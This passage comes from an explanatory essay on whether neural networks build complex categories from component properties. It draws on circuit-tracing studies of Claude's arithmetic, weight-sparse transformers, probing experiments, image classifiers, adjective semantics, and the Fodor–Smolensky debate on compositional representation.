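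The "_6 + _9" latent is a conjunction detector, like the neuron that computed ReLU(R + A − 1) for red apples. The two properties it detects belong to different numbers in the prompt, so in that respect it is still like the car. The final step is closer to the red apple, because ending in 5 and being near 92 are properties of the same number. If "near" means within five, only 95 has both.

Arithmetic also lets researchers check what a latent responds to much more thoroughly than usual. Ameisen and colleagues recorded each latent's activity on all 10,000 problems that add two numbers from 0 to 99, which describes it completely for that set. From examples in ordinary text, they had mistaken a "_6 + _9" latent, which detects a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9, for one that detects any sum ending in 5. If they had relied on text alone, they would have put the conjunction of the two final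 digits in the wrong place in the circuit.

The graph describes the transcoder's version of the computation, so the researchers tested it by changing activity in Claude itself. They set a group of latents to the negative of their original values and measured the effect on the other latents and on the answer. Suppressing the final-digit latents for either number also suppressed the latents for "_6 + _9", for a sum ending in 5 and for a sum ending in 95, but left those for a sum near 92 mostly intact. Suppressing the latents for rough size disrupted the estimate of the sum but left the final-digit route intact.

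The model's answers changed too. When the researchers suppressed "ends in 6", the model output 98, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9 to get the ones digit. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have produced 92, because 6 plus 6 ends in 2, but the model output 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact numbers.

Text that doesn't look like arithmetic provides a better test. The "_6 + _9" latent is also active when the model predicts the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this latent with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. The last digit changed as the graph predicts, so the latent has the same role in a citation as in a sum.

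Lindsey and colleagues give changes in the output more weight than changes in other latents. Their method holds some activity fixed while they intervene, so a few of the internal effects must agree with the graph. The method doesn't guarantee that the answers and the swapped year will agree with it, and together these results are good evidence that Claude combines information about the two final digits to get the last digit of the answer.

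Other models also reuse arithmetic. In *a geometric calculator*, the interpretability company Goodfire describes how Llama 3.1 8B works out which month comes six months after August. The model turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts the result to February. Goodfire describes the numbers as positions on circles in activation space rather than as separate latents for digits. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their latents may not be the simplest way to divide up addition, and that some of the less important ones could be artefacts of such periodic patterns.

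### What the graphs leave out

These examples are successes the researchers selected. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then the mechanisms they describe are a small fraction of what the model does. A circuit with recognisable parts is also easier to notice than one without, so we can't infer from the published examples how common such circuits are.

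The replacement is only approximate. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest transcoder had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. In a smaller 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues ran the transcoder without corrections and found that its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. They had excluded prompts that the model got wrong or on which it was at least 80% confident, so the test was harder than average. Error nodes add back what the transcoder misses on a given prompt, but nobody can interpret them. When someone asked Claude to write malware in scrambled capital letters, error nodes accounted for almost all the activity on the scrambled words, and the researchers couldn't trace why it refused.

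Even when the transcoder's outputs match the original model's, it may compute them differently. For a prompt about capital cities, a version with a separate transcoder for each layer showed latents for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthening one another over several layers. The cross-layer version collapsed the Copenhagen latents into the first layer, so its graph did not show this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues also made the same changes in the replacement model and the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the differences grew over further layers. Short links, such as the one from "ends in 6" to "_6 + _9", are therefore more reliable than long chains.

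Because the method holds attention fixed, it also can't explain why information moves from one token to another. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude a multiple-choice question about what year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph showed that the model answered B because a latent for tokens following "(B)" was active, but not how the model had identified 1945 as the right year. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread later published a method that breaks attention down into contributions from pairs of latents, and this method confirmed some hypotheses that the earlier work couldn't test.

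### Networks trained to have simple circuits

Another approach is to train a network whose own weights are easier to follow, so that no replacement model is needed. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each part of the network to zero. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

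They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that could still do it with every other node frozen at its average activity. A node is a neuron or a single channel that carries information between layers. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that were equally good at predicting code. Removing only a circuit's nodes severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary for the tasks as well as sufficient.

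One task is to close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early layer turns the opening mark into two signals. The first is positive for either kind of mark, and the second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head (a unit of an attention layer) then uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to determine which kind to produce.

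One signal corresponds to the token being a quotation mark, and the other to its being double. The model needs both to produce the right output. But the input already has a separate token for each kind of opening mark, so the network receives the two properties combined and then separates them. This is better evidence that networks compute with component properties than that they detect a double quotation mark by first detecting its properties.

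A circuit for nested lists gives a stricter test of the researchers' understanding. The model chooses whether to close one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text and comparing the result with a threshold. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give only 0.02. If this account is right, a long enough list should therefore make the model close one bracket when it should close two. Gao and colleagues found that long lists did cause this mistake, both in their model and in ordinary models of similar ability.

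Sparse training encourages the kind of circuit that the researchers hoped to find, so sparse models are weak evidence about how often such circuits occur in ordinary models. In a first attempt to connect the two, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps between their activations. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used the maps to make the corresponding change in the ordinary model. The ordinary model's probability of producing a single quotation mark rose steeply. They tried this on only two tasks, and the effect was weaker on the second.

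Even the sparse models aren't fully readable, because in the circuits for harder tasks, many concepts are still spread over several nodes that also do other things. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, which rules out training the largest models this way. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights and finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones can be explained individually. This was not true of dense models, including Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model used as a control.

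### Unit tests for Fodor's constituents

Researchers who study circuits usually start with a network's behavior and look for the mechanism behind it. In two studies, Ellie Pavlick's group at Brown University instead started with categories whose components they had chosen, and tested whether networks represent those components separately.

Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, turned some of Fodor's conditions on concepts into tests that a network can pass or fail. They generated pictures in 18 classes, each combining one of three layouts, one of three shapes and one of two outlines. A "dax", for example, consisted of smooth ovals in a horizontal row. They tested five image networks. They trained two of them on these pictures and left the other three, which had already learned from large collections of photographs, unchanged.

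The researchers used linear probes to read the class and the components from each network's output vector. To remove a component such as layout, they found the direction that best separated the three layouts and projected that direction out of the vectors.

| Test | What a network had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Give the right class when only one component of a picture changes | About 98% correct |
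| Reuse | Let a probe for a component work on classes it hadn't seen in training | About 75% correct in the harder version, better in the easier one |
| Modularity | Lose one component without losing the others | Largely passed |
| Causation | Lose the ability to tell classes apart by the removed component, and no other ability | All five failed |

In the harder version of the reuse test, the probe learned each component from a single class. For instance, it might learn "horizontal" only from daxes and then be tested on rows of rectangles. A score of 75% is well above chance, which is 33% for layout and shape and 50% for outline. Together with the modularity result, this score suggests that the networks represented a horizontal layout in much the same way regardless of shape.

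The researchers used a causal test to check whether the class labels depended on those representations. After they removed layout, the classifier should have had to guess between a dax and a class that differed from it only in layout, but its accuracy stayed far above chance. Repeating the removal reduced its accuracy but also damaged the components that the researchers were trying to keep.

Lovering and Pavlick suggest that the networks might represent both the components and the whole class, but that the classifier uses only the whole. If so, the description claim could be true of part of the representation without explaining how the network gets the label. But they also say the removal method may be at fault, because it collapses one direction at a time and the classifier could have used layout information from another. In earlier layers, they found that components became detectable before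 whole classes, as the mechanism claim predicts. Yet in most networks, the probes for components and the probe for the class made different mistakes on the same pictures until the final layer.

The test is also limited for the three unchanged networks because they had never learned what a dax is. The researchers added a probe to pick out daxes, so the result shows how that probe used each network's output and can't show how the network itself would build a dax detector.

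### Removing one half of a rule

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, avoided this problem by training networks on a combined rule and then looking for its components in the weights. In one task, a network sees four pictures, each with two shapes, and has to find the odd one out. In three of the pictures, one shape is both inside the other and touching it. The network could learn these two properties separately or learn the look of the combination as a whole, and it would give the same answers during training either way.

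After a network had learned the rule, the researchers froze its weights and searched for a small subset of them that could detect "inside" without regard to "touching". They tested this subnetwork on problems where the odd picture broke only the "inside" half of the rule, and on problems where it broke only the "touching" half. They then deleted the subnetwork and tested what was left. If the network handles the two halves separately, the subnetwork should do better on "inside" problems and the remaining network should do better on "touching" problems. If the network has learned only the combination, neither difference should appear.

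The other picture tasks combined the number of shapes with whether one shape was inside or touching another. For text, the researchers used BERT-Small, a four-layer language model, and rules such as "the subject is singular and the verb is singular". In both domains, the networks that learned the tasks generally showed the expected differences. Subnetworks found in repeated searches for the same property overlapped heavily, while those for different properties overlapped little.

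The researchers left out one image architecture because it never learned the tasks. When an image network called ResNet50 learned a rule about number and touching, they could isolate "touching" in a small subnetwork, but "number" was spread more widely. They also ran the same search on networks with random weights, because selecting weights is a kind of training and might create an ability that the network didn't have. Three sets of results, including the one for "number", did not differ significantly from those of the random networks, but the rest did.

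This is the closest of these experiments to the red apple case. Being inside and touching are both relations between the same two shapes, so a network can't separate them by using different parts of the image, as it can with wheels and windows. Deleting weights harmed the detection of one property more than the other, which is causal evidence of a kind that Lovering and Pavlick didn't find. But the experiment doesn't identify a unit that combines the two results, and the method can find only the components that researchers think to look for.

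Separate parts may also not be reusable. Lepori and colleagues discuss earlier work by Róbert Csordás and others, who found separate subnetworks for addition and multiplication in one network. In other tasks, subnetworks that solved one portion of a dataset often failed on another portion, even though both needed the same operations. A subnetwork that works only for the combinations it was trained on is less reusable than Fodor's concept RED, which a person can use in any thought about red things.

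Later work has looked for parts that do transfer. In a seminar, Pavlick (2024) described an experiment that separates the operation "capital city of" from the country it applies to. The researchers repeatedly gave a language model random words followed by "China", which primed it to produce "China" without hinting that capitals were relevant. They could then measure how far the operation alone moved the model towards "Beijing". The interventions on Claude's arithmetic come closer to meeting Lovering and Pavlick's causal test, since suppressing the latents for a final digit suppressed the latent for the pair.

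### Whether networks have to build this way

In a few cases, it is possible to prove that a network needs an intermediate step. Ameisen and colleagues give one for addition. Suppose that a single unit reads only which two numbers are in the problem, so that its total is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second, plus a bias. Then:

total(1, 4) + total(2, 3) = total(1, 3) + total(2, 4)

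Both sides contain the same contributions, in a different order. If the unit fires for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so at least one total on the right is also positive. The unit must then fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4 as well, so it can't be a detector for sums of 5. As with the goldfish, a weighted sum with a cut-off can't separate the right inputs from the wrong ones. The network needs intermediate detectors, and in Claude these include the "_6 + _9" latent and others like it.

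This doesn't make the mechanism claim a necessity for complex categories in general. "Ends in 5" is a broader category than "_6 + _9", and the network reaches it through detectors for narrower ones. Olah and colleagues found the same order in InceptionV1's dog detectors. Over several layers, the network keeps separate detectors for dog heads that face left and dog heads that face right, and only then combines them into neurons that respond to a dog head facing either way. A left-facing dog head is a complex category, and here its detector comes *before* the detector for dog heads in general. The network does build it from simpler detectors, for things such as eyes, snouts and fur, but not from detectors for the two properties in its description. (Some more direct connections bypass the left and right pathways.)

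A network that has detectors for the parts can also learn the combination directly. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Latents for Dallas activated latents for Texas, which combined with latents for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas latents with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento", so the intermediate step affected the answer. But they also found a shortcut operating alongside this two-step route, of the sort a model could learn by memorising similar sentences. A network can also detect a whole category without first detecting its component properties.

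## The case that a complex category can have a detector of its own

The mechanism claim isn't true of every possible network, as the world of red and green apples and balls shows. Suppose a network receives its input on four lines, one for each kind of object, so that a red apple arrives as (1, 0, 0, 0). A neuron with weights (1, 0, 0, 0) and a bias of zero then fires only for red apples. No line or neuron in this network is active for both red objects or for both apples, so the network has no detector for red or for apple.

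Suppose instead that the input has one line for colour, R, which is 1 for red and 0 for green, and one for kind, A, which is 1 for an apple and 0 for a ball. A neuron that reads only one line can't pick out red apples, because R is also 1 for a red ball and A is also 1 for a green apple. A red-apple detector must use both lines, as ReLU(R + A − 1) does. The mechanism claim holds here because the lines are detectors for red and for apple.

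The code with arbitrary labels falls in between. The red apple was the only object with both activations at zero, so a neuron that computes ReLU(1 − a − b) from the activations a and b detects it. The first activation happens to mark green objects. No weighted sum of the two activations with a cut-off can pick out apples, so this network can detect red apples one layer before it can detect apples in general.

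The training data matter too. If a network with lines for colour and kind trains only on red apples and green balls, a neuron can detect red apples without error by reading R alone. It would need to read A as well only if the data also included red balls.

The four-line input leaves out how the objects were sorted onto the lines. Whatever sorted them may have detected red and apple first, but it didn't need to, because it could have compared each picture with stored templates. A network that starts from pixels does have to compute something simpler before it can recognise an apple, but the simpler things could be edges and patches of texture rather than the properties we would use to describe the category.

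### Why a network might learn a dedicated unit

One reason a complex category can have its own detector is that it may appear often in the training data. Training reduces a network's average error, so common inputs influence the weights more than rare ones do. If red apples make up a large share of the data, a unit that responds only to their overall look can reduce that error enough to be useful.

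Such a unit can also be more reliable. Suppose separate detectors for red and apple each give a yes or no, with a cut-off at 0.5. An apple in poor light might score 0.4 for redness and 0.9 for shape, and the red detector would reject it. A unit that adds up the evidence before applying a cut-off could still accept it. A short article about brains, *Localist representation can improve efficiency for detection and counting* (*Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, 2000), makes a related point. It argues that dedicated units are an efficient way to detect important events in noisy data, and that distributed codes are more versatile but need more neurons to detect those events as well.

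A second reason is that the combination may have consequences that its components don't predict. Suppose a sorting machine must keep red apples and green balls and reject green apples and red balls. A neuron that reads only R and A can't do this, for the same reason that a single neuron couldn't detect sums of 5. Its totals for the two objects to keep always add up to the same number as its totals for the two to reject, so the first two can't both be higher. With one unit per combination, a neuron can do it with weights of 1 for the two objects to keep and −1 for the two to reject. Olah makes the same point about a neuron that should fire for black circles and white triangles but not for white circles or black triangles.

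Finally, a combination may have a cue of its own. Fodor's Night-Flying Bluebird has a distinctive song, and a network that detects the song doesn't need to detect blue things or night-fliers. Frequency and unusual consequences explain why a network would have a unit for red apples, but that unit could still get its input from detectors for red and for apple. When a combination has a distinctive cue, the network can detect it without using detectors for its parts.

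### Recognising objects from local cues

Some image classifiers rely heavily on such cues. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) modified a convolutional neural network (CNN), the same type of network as InceptionV1. They called their version BagNet, and each of its final units received input from only a small square patch of the picture. The network scored every patch for each of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and then averaged the scores, so the positions of the patches did not affect the result.

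BagNet's five best guesses included the correct category 87.6% of the time when it used patches 33 pixels wide from pictures 224 pixels wide. With patches 17 pixels wide, it matched AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012.

Brendel and Bethge then looked for the patches that gave the most evidence for each category. For the tench, a large fish, these often showed fingers against a greenish background, because people tend to hold up a tench for the camera. For grooms, they showed the place where a suit meets a neck. Neither cue is a component property of the category.

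The bicycle is a less clear counterexample to the circuits view. BagNet adds up evidence from separate patches, so a picture of five loose wheels would give it more evidence for "bicycle" than a photograph of a bicycle. But wheels are parts of a bicycle, so BagNet does use parts. Unlike InceptionV1's car detector, it ignores how they are arranged.

BagNet could use only local cues, so its success shows only that such cues are *sufficient* for most of ImageNet. Brendel and Bethge also tested ordinary networks. When they scrambled pictures to destroy the overall shape of objects but keep the statistics of local features, the accuracy of one of these networks, VGG-16, fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. When they masked several regions of a picture at once, the effect on VGG-16 was close to the sum of the effects of masking each region separately, if the regions were more than about 30 pixels apart.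 Deeper and more accurate networks combined information from distant regions to a greater extent.

At about the same time, Robert Geirhos and colleagues argued that CNNs trained on ImageNet are biased towards texture. They made pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture, and found that people mostly classified them by shape and networks by texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute this reading. The texture in those pictures also included colours and pieces of outline, and it covered the background as well as the object. The people in the study answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

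Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time instead of putting two cues in conflict. They cut pictures into a 3 by 3 or 6 by 6 grid and shuffled the pieces, smoothed away fine texture, or removed the colour. They tested networks and 20 people, who saw each picture for a fifth of a second. The percentages below are accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals.

| | Shuffled, 3 by 3 | Shuffled, 6 by 6 | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
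|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP, trained on pictures with captions | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The older kind of network depended most on local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a handle. The same architecture depended on it much less after modern training, and CLIP came close to the human results. The 27.6% may overstate the dependence, because the shuffled pictures contain artificial edges between pieces that could cause errors unrelated to shape.

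Burgert and colleagues also found that networks trained on medical images generally relied more on colour, while networks trained on aerial and satellite images relied more on texture. This fits the point made with the red apples and green balls, that a network uses whichever properties separate the categories in its training set.

Some recent models clearly use the arrangement of an object's parts. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, generated pairs of pictures, with each pair made from the same 16 square pieces in different orders. For example, the pieces form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. A model scored a point only if it recognised both pictures, so guessing among the nine categories would score about 1%.

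Scores varied widely across 86 models. BagNets scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, and an ordinary ResNet50 scored 16.7%. Two transformers had almost the same accuracy on ImageNet, but the one trained on category labels scored 23.6%, while SigLIP, which was trained on pictures with text, scored 77.8%. Accuracy on ImageNet is therefore a poor guide to whether a model uses the arrangement.

Doshi and colleagues also examined how DINOv2, a high-scoring model, does it. When they let each piece of the picture in the middle layers exchange information only with its close neighbours, the score collapsed. Allowing exchanges only between distant pieces had little effect. In another strong model, early layers represented two pictures as similar if they had the same pieces, while the final layers did so only if they showed the same kind of animal.

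This is evidence against the idea that all vision models rely only on details like fingers and suit collars. It is weaker evidence that a model can detect a complex category without first detecting its parts. The pieces are arbitrary squares, and the same square can show part of a wolf's head in one picture and part of an elephant's leg in the other. A model could combine the squares into detectors for heads and legs first, or detect the whole animal directly. Doshi and colleagues note that their test doesn't directly probe composition from parts.

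### Keeping track of which property belongs to which object

So far there has been one object at a time. With two, a network that represents each property separately can lose track of which object has which property. Suppose that it represents a scene by adding up the directions for all the properties in it. A red triangle with a green circle gives:

red + triangle + green + circle

A green triangle with a red circle gives the same sum as a red triangle with a green circle, because both scenes add the same four directions. The *binding problem* is that the sum doesn't show which color belongs to which shape. The table shows both scenes in a code with one unit per property and in a code with one conjunction detector per color-shape pair.

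| Scene | Red, green, triangle, circle | Red triangle, red circle, green triangle, green circle |
|---|---|---|
| Red triangle and green circle | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 1) |
| Green triangle and red circle | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1, 0) |

Later layers can't recover the information lost in the middle column. They receive the same input for both scenes, so they must respond to both in the same way. In the right-hand column the two scenes are represented differently, so one more neuron can distinguish them. Olah lists this as an advantage of giving every pair its own neuron, since the layer can then represent any set of coloured shapes, such as a red circle together with a blue square.

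The binding problem is a good argument for conjunction detectors but a poor argument against the mechanism claim, because a network can build conjunction detectors from detectors for the components. An image network starts with the two objects in different places, so at each position it can compute ReLU(red + triangle − 1) from local detectors for red and for triangles. It can then add up the results over the whole picture and still keep the pairs apart. If it added up the red and triangle detectors separately first, it could not recover which color belonged to which shape.

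The argument counts against the description claim if the claim is that a plain sum of component directions represents the whole scene. It doesn't apply to a single object, or to a network that keeps each object in its own vector, as a language model does to some extent with its tokens. A network could also mark the pairs without a neuron for each, for example by using the tensor products that Smolensky proposed.

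Conjunction detectors for pairs of properties may not be enough when objects have more than two properties. If objects differ in size, colour and shape, two different scenes with several objects each can contain the same pairs of properties, and only a detector for all three properties would be sure to tell the scenes apart.

### Categories that are not the overlap of their parts

A red-apple detector that fires when both red and apple are present works only if red apples are simply the things that are red and are apples. Many adjectives don't combine with nouns this way. Partee (2007), in *Compositionality and coercion in semantics*, reviews a classification that she and Hans Kamp discussed in 1995. "Carnivorous" is *intersective*, because carnivorous mammals are exactly the things that are both carnivorous and mammals. "Skilful" is only *subsective*, because a skilful surgeon is always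 a surgeon, but a skilful surgeon who plays the violin may not be a skilful violinist.

This is a problem if a network detects skilful violinists by combining a detector for violinists with one for skilful people, because Francis would activate both. The network needs to detect skill *at the violin*, which it may have to learn separately from skill at surgery.

Red hair, which is red only by the standards of hair, is easier to handle. Kamp and Partee explained such cases with a rule that they called the Head Primacy Principle: interpret the noun first, and then adjust the adjective to the things the noun picks out. A network can do something similar with a different threshold for each noun. Suppose that R measures redness from 0 to 1, and that H and A are 1 for hair and for apples. The figures are invented:

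red hair: ReLU(R + H − 1.2)

red apple: ReLU(R + A − 1.5)

Hair with a redness of 0.4 activates the red-hair neuron, since 0.4 + 1 − 1.2 = 0.2. Brown hair, at 0.1, doesn't. An apple with a redness of 0.4 is mostly yellow or green and doesn't activate the red-apple neuron, since 0.4 + 1 − 1.5 is negative. Both neurons use the same measure of redness, so the mechanism claim still holds. But no single yes-or-no detector for red would work for both, and the network has to learn a separate threshold for each noun.

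"Stone lion" creates a different difficulty, because no lion is made of stone. Kamp and Partee also proposed a Non-Vacuity Principle, under which listeners interpret a phrase, if they can, so that it applies to some things and not to others. Partee suggests that this principle overrides Head Primacy for "stone lion", and that people stretch "lion" to cover statues of lions. An image network might not have this difficulty. If its lion detector responds to the shape of a lion, it also fires for statues, and the network can combine it with a detector for stone.

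A fake gun is harder to explain as the overlap of fake things and guns. On the traditional view, "fake" is a *privative* adjective, meaning that a fake gun is never a gun, so that overlap is empty. Partee thinks people stretch "gun" to include fake ones. Otherwise the question "Is that gun real or fake?" would make no sense, and "real" would never add anything. She also has evidence from Polish, in which speakers can put some adjectives and their nouns at opposite ends of a sentence. They can do this with the words for "large", "skilful" and "counterfeit", but not with those for "alleged" or "potential". It would be odd for "counterfeit" to behave like "large" if it were privative.

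Ross (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and fake reefs*, argues that such inferences aren't confined to one class of adjectives. For example, a stone lion isn't a living lion, although "stone" isn't usually privative. Ross therefore proposes a rule that resolves contradictions between adjective and noun as it combines them, instead of starting from their overlap.

Whichever analysis is right, a network can't detect fake guns by combining "looks fake" with "looks like a gun". Fake guns, fake fur and fake websites don't share a common look, and a good fake gun looks just like a real one. A working detector would need another cue, such as an orange tip on the barrel or a sentence that mentions a stage prop. Many such cues are specific to fake guns, so the category may well need its own detector.

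These examples are all consistent with the conceptual claim. A person may still need the concepts FAKE and GUN to have the concept FAKE GUN, even though she can't find fake guns by looking for things that fall under both.

### The cost of dedicated units

The obvious objection to dedicated units is that a network would need too many of them. With three shapes and five colours, it needs 3 × 5 = 15 units to have one for each combination, but only 3 + 5 = 8 to have one for each shape and each colour. Adding two sizes raises these totals to 30 and 10. Fodor's argument from productivity concerns indefinitely many thoughts, and no network could have a separate unit for each of them.

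The number of units matters less if each unit doesn't need its own neuron. Olah points out that four neurons that are either on or off can form 16 patterns, enough to give each of the 15 coloured shapes its own. Each combination is still a separate feature, but the features share neurons in superposition. This code uses half as many neurons as the one with separate units for shapes and colours.

But a code this dense works only for one object at a time, so it loses the advantage that conjunction detectors had in the binding problem. Suppose that the pattern for a red circle is (1, 1, 0, 0) and the pattern for a blue square is (0, 0, 1, 1). If both are present, all four neurons are on, which is probably the pattern for some third shape. As with the arbitrary labels, a linear probe can't pick out most of the components. Olah adds that the code generally can't represent an object between the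 listed ones, such as a purple square with rounded corners.

The other objection is that dedicated units don't help with combinations that never occurred in training. Suppose that a neuron has to learn to output 1 for red things and 0 for green things, and that it sees a red apple, a green apple and a green ball, but never a red ball. With one line for colour and one for kind, the three examples determine the neuron's weights:

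| Training object | Input (R, A) | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Green ball | (0, 0) | bias = 0 |
| Green apple | (0, 1) | weight for A + bias = 0 |
| Red apple | (1, 1) | weight for R + weight for A + bias = 1 |

The bias and the weight for A must both be 0, and the weight for R must be 1. The neuron's output is therefore correct the first time its input is a red ball, (1, 0).

If each combination has its own line, the line for red balls is zero throughout training. The examples don't constrain its weight, and ordinary training leaves it at its initial value. Learning about red apples doesn't affect that weight, so the neuron's answer for a red ball is right only by luck.

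The philosopher Gareth Evans used a similar contrast to ask how we could tell which kind of system a speaker has. *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) describes his example, a language with 10 names and 10 predicates that can form 100 sentences. One speaker might know the meanings of the 20 words and a rule for combining them, while another might have learned the meaning of each sentence separately. They would agree about every sentence, and some philosophers doubted that any behaviour could tell them apart. Evans suggested introducing a new name in one sentence and checking whether the speaker understands it in others, which a speaker who had learned whole sentences would have no way to do.

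If a network can handle new combinations, that is strong evidence that it doesn't have *only* dedicated units. But it could still have a unit for red apples, because red apples are so common, as well as detectors for red and apple. Claude used a similar arrangement to answer a question about Dallas, with one route through Texas and a shortcut alongside it. In such a network, the mechanism claim may be true for some categories and false for others, and both routes may contribute to detecting a single category.

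Ross found that both people and large language models draw sensible inferences from adjective–noun pairs that are new to them. A model could in principle do this by comparing a new phrase with similar ones it has already seen, without combining the meanings of the words. Ross tested that possibility with a computer model of analogy and an experiment in which people reasoned by analogy, and neither gave the expected answers for all the phrases. The language models must therefore have some way to go beyond stored combinations and simple comparison, but their answers alone can't show whether they represent the adjective and the noun separately.

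## The case that properties combine by adding directions

A network can represent a red apple without having a unit that fires only for red apples. If it has one neuron for red and another for apple, firing both is enough. An *additive code* generalizes this from neurons to directions. The vector for a red apple is the direction for red plus the direction for apple, so the vector has parts even though no unit combines them.

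Transformers produce such sums easily, because each layer adds its output to the vector that a token already has. In the phrase "red apple", the vector for the token "apple" might start with the direction for apple, and an attention head might then copy the direction for red from the previous token and add it. A later neuron can read the colour, the kind of fruit or both. To detect red apples in particular, it can compute ReLU(R + A − 1), where R and A are its readings for red and apple. The model doesn't need a red-apple detector if it only has to output the apple's colour.

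If networks combine properties by adding directions, the description claim is true. The mechanism claim applies only if some later unit detects the combination.

### Smolensky's coffee

The additive view goes back to a dispute about whether neural networks can have thoughts with parts. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that classical theories of mind are committed to representations with a combinatorial structure, like sentences, but that connectionist theories, which model the mind as a neural network, are not. Smolensky replied that they had overlooked distributed representations, in which a pattern of activity over many units represents each thing.

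Smolensky's best-known example is a cup of coffee. In it, a network's units stand for small properties such as "upright container", "hot liquid", "burnt smell" and "porcelain surface". Subtracting the pattern for an empty cup from the pattern for a cup with coffee in it leaves a hot liquid, a burnt smell and a brown liquid touching porcelain, among other properties. This represents coffee only as it is in a cup. Subtracting an empty can from a can of coffee gives a different remainder, with dry granules and no hot liquid. He concluded that "coffee" is a real part of both patterns, but that the part varies with its context. The different coffee vectors resemble one another, but none is the true coffee vector.

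This is weaker than an additive code. In the world of red and green apples and balls, the code was additive if going from green to red changed the vector by the same amount for an apple as for a ball. Coffee changes the cup's vector and the can's vector by different amounts. Context-dependent parts also don't meet the requirement of Fodor's explanation of how people understand "the brown cow", which is that "brown" contributes the same thing to every phrase. If its contribution varied, someone who understood "brown cow" and "white house" might not understand "brown house". Context-dependent parts could explain why people *usually* understand new combinations, but they don't guarantee that people will.

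### Tensor products

Smolensky also proposed a more exact way to combine vectors, called the tensor product. To combine a colour with a shape, the network multiplies every number in the colour's vector by every number in the shape's vector and keeps all the results. The network then represents a scene by adding the tensor products of its objects.

This solves the binding problem for two scenes that have the same plain sum, a red triangle with a green circle and a green triangle with a red circle. For example, one pair of units could represent colour, with red as (1, 1) and green as (1, −1), and another pair could represent shape, with triangle as (1, 1) and circle as (1, −1).

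| Object or scene | Tensor product |
|---|---|
| Red triangle | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
| Green circle | (1, −1, −1, 1) |
| **Red triangle and green circle** | **(2, 0, 0, 2)** |
| Green triangle | (1, 1, −1, −1) |
| Red circle | (1, −1, 1, −1) |
| **Green triangle and red circle** | **(2, 0, 0, −2)** |

The two scenes now have different vectors, and a network can compute the triangle's colour from either one. It multiplies the first two numbers by the triangle's (1, 1), adds the results and halves the total, then does the same with the last two numbers. This gives (1, 1), which is red, for the first scene and (1, −1), which is green, for the second. The circle doesn't affect the result because its vector is at right angles to the triangle's.

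With these vectors, none of the four numbers is a red-triangle detector, since each is 1 or −1 for every object. If red is instead (1, 0), green is (0, 1), and the shapes use the same two vectors, the tensor product for a red triangle is (1, 0, 0, 0), which is the familiar code with one neuron per combination. Dedicated conjunction detectors are therefore a special case of tensor products, and both need equally many numbers. If colours take 50 numbers and shapes take 200, their tensor product takes 10,000.

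Tensor products aren't additive in the sense the description claim requires, because the effect of changing a color depends on the shape. Going from green to red adds (0, 0, 2, 2) to a triangle but (0, 0, 2, −2) to a circle. The network adds the vectors for whole objects, but it forms each object's vector by multiplying the vectors for its properties.

### Parts that a network encodes but doesn't contain

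On Smolensky's account, the vectors encode the same tree-like structures that classical theories use. Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, rejected this as an explanation of how concepts compose. He argued that a structure that a vector merely encodes doesn't cause anything. In his view, the activities of the units are the causes, and the concept RED is not one of those activities.

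Eight years earlier, the philosopher Tim van Gelder had distinguished two kinds of compositionality in *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes* (1989), and his distinction suggests an answer to Fodor's complaint. In the *concatenative* kind, the parts are physically present in the whole, as the word "red" is in "red apple". The *functional* kind requires only reliable procedures for building the whole from its parts and recovering the parts from the whole. For example, if 5 stands for red and 7 for apple, the number 2⁵ × 3⁷ = 69,984 can encode the pair. Its digits include neither 5 nor 7, but factorising it recovers both as exponents.

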